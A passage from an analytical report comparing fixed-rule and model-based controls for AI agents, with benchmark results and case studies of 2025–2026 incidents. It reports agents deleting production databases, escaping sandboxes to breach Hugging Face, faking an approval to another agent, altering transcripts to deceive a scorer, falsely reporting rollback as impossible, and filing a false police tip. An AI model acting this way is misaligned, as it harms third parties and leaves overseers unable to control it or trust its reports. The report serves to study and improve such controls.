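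The gain also depended on the choice of tasks, rising from 12 points to 30 on eight tasks picked because they often led to violations. Reddy and colleagues tested the gates on tasks they already had when they wrote the gates, and they did not try simply stating the rules more forcefully in the prompt.

### When enforcement lowers success

Other tests of fixed rules had mixed results:

| Test | Success without rules | Success with rules |
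|---|---|---|
| Airline desk, Gemma 4 26B (Yu and colleagues) | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| Retail desk, same model | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Three service desks, five Qwen models, refusals unexplained (Sankar and colleagues) | 72.7% | 68.9% |
| Same, refusals explained | 72.7% | 70.9% |
| AgentDojo travel, Gemma 4 26B (Yu and colleagues) | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| AgentDojo banking, same model | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| AgentDojo office work, same model | 87.5% | 65.0% |
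| AgentDojo Slack, same model | 90.5% | 14.3% |

The changes on the retail desk and on the travel and banking tasks are small enough to be due to chance. The airline gain on a single attempt could also be chance, but the gain in solving an airline task two, three or four times in a row is statistically significant.

Runs counted as successful can also violate the policy. If each change needs its own confirmation, 52 of the 239 successful retail desk runs without rules broke the policy, compared with 11 of 229 with rules. The share of all runs that succeeded without a violation rose from 41.0% without rules to 47.8% with them. If one confirmation can cover several changes, that share barely changed.

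Explaining refusals helps agents recover only slightly. In Sankar and colleagues' tests, agents later completed 9.1% of the refused actions properly when they received an explanation, compared with 5.5% when they did not. Many of the remaining actions were forbidden outright, so the operator would not want agents to complete them.

Very strict rules can stop agents from completing ordinary tasks. Sankar and colleagues also ran agents that could read records but had no permission to change anything. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. Success on telephone support tasks, which rarely needed changes, stayed at about 75%.

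Fixed rules cause much less delay than checks by a language model. Yu and colleagues' fixed-rule checks took about 3 microseconds each, and simulated conversations averaged 21.3 seconds with them and 20.1 seconds without. When a language model checked each change instead, conversations averaged 37.1 seconds, and task success did not differ significantly from that with fixed rules.

### Payments and research

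Fixed rules suit payments because the important facts are almost always of the same kind. A payment has an amount, a recipient and usually an order, and the organisation already keeps records of all three. Costa and colleagues found that many of AgentDojo's banking and Slack tasks depend on data the agent has to read first, yet Yu and colleagues' rules lowered scores far less on banking (8 points) than on Slack (76 points).

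The most likely reason is that the banking rule allows any recipient the user has named or paid before. The Slack rules have no similar record, so they block any channel, person or web address that the agent found by reading, even when the task requires it. In 8 of 288 attacked runs, however, the banking rule allowed the agent to send an unwanted payment to somebody the user had paid before.

The banking figure is also somewhat optimistic, because Yu and colleagues wrote the policy themselves. They revised it after the first version, which required a separate confirmation, interfered with ordinary tasks. An operator would have to do similar work whenever the job changed.

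Research is harder to govern this way because nobody can list the useful sources or the right steps beforehand. If the shop asks an agent to find out why kettle returns have doubled, the agent may need to follow a link from a supplier's notice to a forum and then to a safety report. Fixed rules can still cap what the agent spends, block its access to customer records and hold its report until a person approves it. They can't be used to judge whether a source is relevant or a conclusion follows. The Slack result suggests that rules about sources would block a lot of useful work, but those tasks are short, and the result could be different for a long research project.

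### What evidence would settle it

The most useful test would apply rules to work their authors had never seen. An organisation could give its real policy to several teams, with some writing rules by hand and others correcting a model's drafts. It would then freeze the rules, and agents would handle the next six months of tickets under each set. For comparison, other agents would handle the same tickets on a test system, some with the policy only in their prompts and some with a learned guard.

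Experienced staff would decide which actions the policy allows without seeing the controls' results. The organisation could then count wrong refusals, wrong approvals, tasks completed without a violation and hours spent writing the rules. It should also report how much of the policy it turned into rules. Yu and colleagues' compiler found candidate rules in only 6 of the 8 sections of the airline policy and 8 of the 12 sections of the retail policy.

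The staff would also have to agree with each other. When Yu and colleagues compared their handwritten rules with Claude Sonnet 4.5's judgements on 160 changes, the results matched only about half the time. Of 77 disagreements about the encoded parts of the policy, 43 were over what the policy meant. If experienced staff disagreed that often, the organisation would need to rewrite the policy before anyone could tell whether a rule was right.

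A low and steady rate of wrong refusals over the six months would show that fixed rules can control the agent in that job with little upkeep. The organisation should then repeat the test on research tasks. If the frozen rules refused more and more legitimate research as new questions came in, that would be good evidence that research tasks need a judge, with fixed rules only for the few actions that could do serious harm.

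## What the incidents of 2025 and 2026 show about each control

Unlike experiments, which test controls on tasks that researchers chose, incidents show what happened when agents had real access. But most of the details come from the company that ran the agent or the customer who suffered the damage, and both have reasons to slant their accounts.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent had enough access to delete a production database, and did so despite its instructions. Its false report that a rollback was impossible could have led the owner to give up on recoverable data.

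In April 2026, a similar deletion happened at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database and the backups stored with it in a single request to Railway, the company's hosting provider. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* dates the deletion to 24 April and reports that the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate system for testing changes.

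Crane blamed the systems around the model more than the model's decision, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*. The agent had access to a key with broad permissions, so a task in the test system could reach the live system. Railway accepted the deletion without asking for confirmation and kept the backups on the same storage volume as the data.

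A key that worked only in the test system would have made the request fail, whatever the agent decided. A confirmation step would also have helped if someone other than the agent had to confirm. Monitoring would have made little difference, because the deletion took about nine seconds.

PocketOS began by rebuilding what it could by hand. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that the disruption lasted 30 hours and that the data has since been restored, according to Crane and the provider. A copy of the data therefore presumably survived the deletion request, but PocketOS did not have one ready to use.

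### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The test used tens of thousands of agents. Each could run code in a sandbox and install software packages through an internal service. The agents were not supposed to reach the internet or communicate with each other.

They did both by exploiting flaws in the package service, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report says they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

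Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack.

The sandbox blocked direct internet access but let agents use a package service that was itself connected to the internet. GitLab's warning that every allowed service extends an agent's reach applies here. OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent's attempt to connect, but the agent then found a way through the package service.

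OpenAI had also left several learned guards and other safeguards off to measure what the models could do without them. It later tested some of these safeguards on the same kind of task. The instructions and harness from its public products reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by more than a hundredfold. A model that reviews risky tool calls would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. OpenAI also says its current monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

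These results support using judgement as a second layer, but OpenAI had improved its monitors using what the investigation found, so they might do less well on an attack that nobody has studied. If a hundredfold reduction applied evenly to the 700 attackers, seven would remain, and even one could be enough because the agents shared what they discovered.

### Alerts that did not stop the test

OpenAI had several warnings before the breach:

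- **Late May:** An internal team saw agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym, but the on-call responders advised that they did not need to stop the test.
- **5 July:** Another alert followed the failure of the package service. Staff found that agents had taken administrator control of it, took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials.
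- **7 July:** OpenAI resumed its security tests on a rebuilt service. Agents were back on the internet the next day.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The monitoring detected the problem at least twice, but OpenAI lacked a rule about which alerts had to stop a test and a reliable way to inform the people who could stop it. The leaders handling the July alert did not know how significant the agents' messages were.

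The repair also closed only the route that staff knew about and left two causes in place. The model still tended to look for other routes, and the test still contained tasks that may have been impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the attack. Agents that could stop and report a task as impossible would have had less reason to look for a way out.

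Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Another alert led OpenAI to its own agents only on 19 July. On 20 July, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation. Comparing the two companies' records helped identify the source, which neither had established alone.

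Stopping everything took longer. OpenAI began shutting down the test soon after the alert, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and started rebuilding the affected systems. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work with the family of models mainly responsible. They found another version still running and stopped it on 29 July, which shows that operators need a complete list of what a stop switch has to stop.

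### A false approval and altered transcripts

One agent paused because it judged the next step to be unauthorised. Another posted "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission. An approval is useful only if the system checks who gave it. In the shop, the gateway should accept Ben's approval only from the approval service and ignore any message claiming that he has approved.

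The records were not entirely reliable either. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had altered about 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated, so that in some places the recorded action was not the one that ran. The changes they saw were all small. The agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer, which they wrongly expected to check how they had reached their answers. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless they concern different records.

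The accounts also differ on motive. OpenAI emphasises that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The outside researchers had six days on site and access to more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. They took no payment, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They did not check OpenAI's own report.

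### Test machines that were connected to the internet

In a simpler failure at Anthropic, Claude was told during security tests that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the machines online. Neither Anthropic nor the partner that ran the tests knew this. A review of 141,006 runs found six in which Claude had gained access to real systems belonging to three organisations.

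In one case, Claude published a harmful software package that was installed on 15 real systems in about an hour. In another, a model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the system was not part of the exercise. Fortune (2026) reports that none of the organisations had detected the intrusions before Anthropic told them.

The machines had no network block, so no agent had to defeat one. Trying to open an outside connection from each machine before the test would have exposed the error in seconds. Instead, everyone relied on the prompt's false description of the set-up.

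The review initially missed an incident that had been in Anthropic's stored transcripts for seven months. In August, while preparing transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic came across a set that its first search had overlooked and found a fourth incident, which dated from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts.

### Forms on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) covers less serious cases. Claude ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, accessed data that required a token or fee, and bypassed limits in a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases found so far had minimal real-world effects.

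The best-documented case is a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page asked for information about an unsolved murder, and the model submitted a message that claimed to be from a witness. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes the model's instructions as reported by Anthropic. They banned logins, new accounts, purchases, entering personal data and destructive submissions, but not submitting forms in general.

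The person who wrote the list did not think of a police tip, which is the kind of oversight critics of fixed rules describe. If the test software had blocked every form submission, it would have stopped the tip without anyone having to foresee it, but it would also have prevented some harmless example tasks.

A clearer instruction might not have been enough. Search Engine Journal described another test in which the same model was told to stop before the final submission of a form. It submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page.

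Claude sent a false homicide tip to a Philadelphia police website on 18 July, and Anthropic found it 72 days later, on 28 September. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that Anthropic then stopped the automated testing and told the police on 7 October. The department called the delay "unacceptable". The tip never reached investigators because the police system had marked it as spam. Officials did not explain why, so the filter may have caught it by luck.

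### How long discovery took

Finding an incident and telling the people affected are separate steps. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian Medicare portal. OpenAI knew about the access in August but did not tell the Australian government until September. Better monitoring could have shortened the time to detection but not the delay in disclosure, which depended on the company's decision. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI contacted the other company on the day it found the connection.

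| Case | Missing or failed control | Who noticed, and when | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Limit on access to live data | The owner | Rollback was possible, although the agent denied it |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Narrow key, confirmation, separate backups | The company, within a day | Data restored after 30 hours of disruption |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Isolation, and action on early alerts | Hugging Face by 16 July; OpenAI traced its agents on 19–20 July | Systems rebuilt and credentials replaced |
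| Medicare portal, June 2026 | Limit on access to outside systems | OpenAI knew in August | Government told in September |
| Anthropic's security tests, from January 2026 | Network block that staff assumed was on | Anthropic, in later reviews; one case took seven months | Affected organisations notified |
| Police tip, July 2026 | Block on submitting forms | Anthropic, after 72 days | Spam filter held the tip; testing stopped |

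The two database deletions were hard to miss because the data was gone. The police tip and the intrusions in Anthropic's tests caused no failure that Anthropic's staff would notice, and somebody found them by searching old records. A company that waits for complaints would probably have missed them for longer. The shop has the same problem with undeserved refunds, since a customer who receives one has little reason to report it.

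Recovery also means something different in each group. PocketOS got its data back. Hugging Face could replace stolen credentials, but nobody can undo an outside agent's copying of private code. A false tip that had reached a detective could have misdirected an investigation before a correction arrived.

### What the companies changed

OpenAI stopped or restricted much of the affected research. It now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or in a test. Staff receive the most serious alerts at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is false. This rule addresses the responders' decision on 27 June to let the test continue. A human response on that timescale would still be far too slow to stop a deletion that takes nine seconds, and OpenAI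 says it is working towards automatic shutdown for severe cases.

OpenAI is also putting two separate layers of network isolation around high-risk work and blocking both direct and indirect routes to the internet. These measures address the failure of the package service more directly. The layers have to be independent so that getting past one doesn't let an agent switch off the other.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that can block an action before the tool call runs, end the task and alert a person. After finding the October cases, Anthropic cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its security and monitoring work reliably. Earlier restrictions had covered only security tests and some other high-risk ones. Anthropic also dropped some public evaluations and moved others offline. According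 to Search Engine Journal, the October report announces no change to web access in customer products.

Anthropic is also fixing or removing training tasks that reward a model for working around restrictions. But it says alignment training alone may not be enough to prevent unintended actions, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. Anthropic therefore calls for several layers of safeguards, restricted access and continuous monitoring. This is a notable concession, from a company that trains its own models, to engineers who want controls outside the model.

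Anthropic says its new detection and blocking tools stopped every reported case in its tests. The company could study those cases before or while building the tools, so, as with ActPlane's revised rules, the result probably overstates how well the tools would do on new cases. Even if the tools blocked ten out of ten new, independent cases, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 26%. A useful test would also measure how often the tools block harmless actions.

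Cutting internet access gives stronger protection if the block works. Anthropic's earlier incidents happened on machines that were supposed to be offline, so the company needs to test the block and retest it whenever the set-up changes.

### Reports since October

In late October, Sabah's *Yapay zeka devi Anthropic, başka bir yapay zeka tarafından hacklendi!* (2026) reported a breach of Anthropic through another company's business software, which its headline attributes to another AI. Anthropic confirmed the intrusion and said it reached a limited area, including sales and personnel systems, but not customer conversations, source code or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The company cut off the access and disabled the software the same day. If that account is right, separation between systems limited the damage after the first control failed.

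Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) reports a November dispute over an agent's work for a customer, the matchmaking company Keeper. Jake Kozloski, who heads Keeper, claims staff told Claude to keep members' stated preferences about looks unless those preferences made the system less accurate. By his account, an agent reviewing the code on 22 October said a person should decide whether to keep preferences about skin tone, but another agent removed them anyway, and Claude reported the change as a repair. Keeper says about 6.5% of the members who had described the looks they wanted lost those preferences entirely.

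Anthropic denies that Claude secretly sabotages work. Kozloski's evidence of intent is also weak, because he found the change by asking a rival company's model to look for sabotage, and the same model summarised the logs. But the alleged sequence would be a control failure even without any intent to harm. The reviewer asked for a human decision, and no software held the change until a person made one. A fixed rule in the system that accepts new code could have held it.

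Later in November, Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January and moved dozens of staff to security, monitoring and related work. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the decision precautionary and said no incident had caused it. The decision therefore shouldn't count as a response to any of these cases.

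### What these cases cannot show

Controls that work seldom make news. If a gateway blocks a harmful deletion, the customer loses no data and has nothing to report. The sample therefore includes many incidents where a control was missing and few where one worked, so counting the failures cannot show which type of control fails most often.

A few controls that worked appear in the reports only because something else failed. During the Hugging Face attack, one agent obtained temporary credentials from a production server. It could use them to read information about that server, but Hugging Face's permissions blocked its wider requests. This is good evidence that narrow credentials limited an agent once, but little evidence of how often they do, since other agents in the same attack gained much broader access.

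The reports rarely give the number of runs that ended without harm. Anthropic's first review is an exception, with six harmful runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. That rate applies to a particular set of security tests and should not be applied to a support desk or a coding agent in ordinary use. The review also did not cover every relevant transcript, since a fourth incident was discovered later.

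Many of the cases also come from AI laboratories testing powerful models, sometimes with safeguards deliberately switched off. They show that isolation matters in such tests, but much less about a customer-service agent whose every refund passes through a gateway, because none of the cases seems to have tested that arrangement.

More independent investigations would help fill some of these gaps. The Decoder reports that METR wants them to determine which safeguards were active, whether agents deceived people or worked together, and whether the company's planned changes would address the causes. METR accepts a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.
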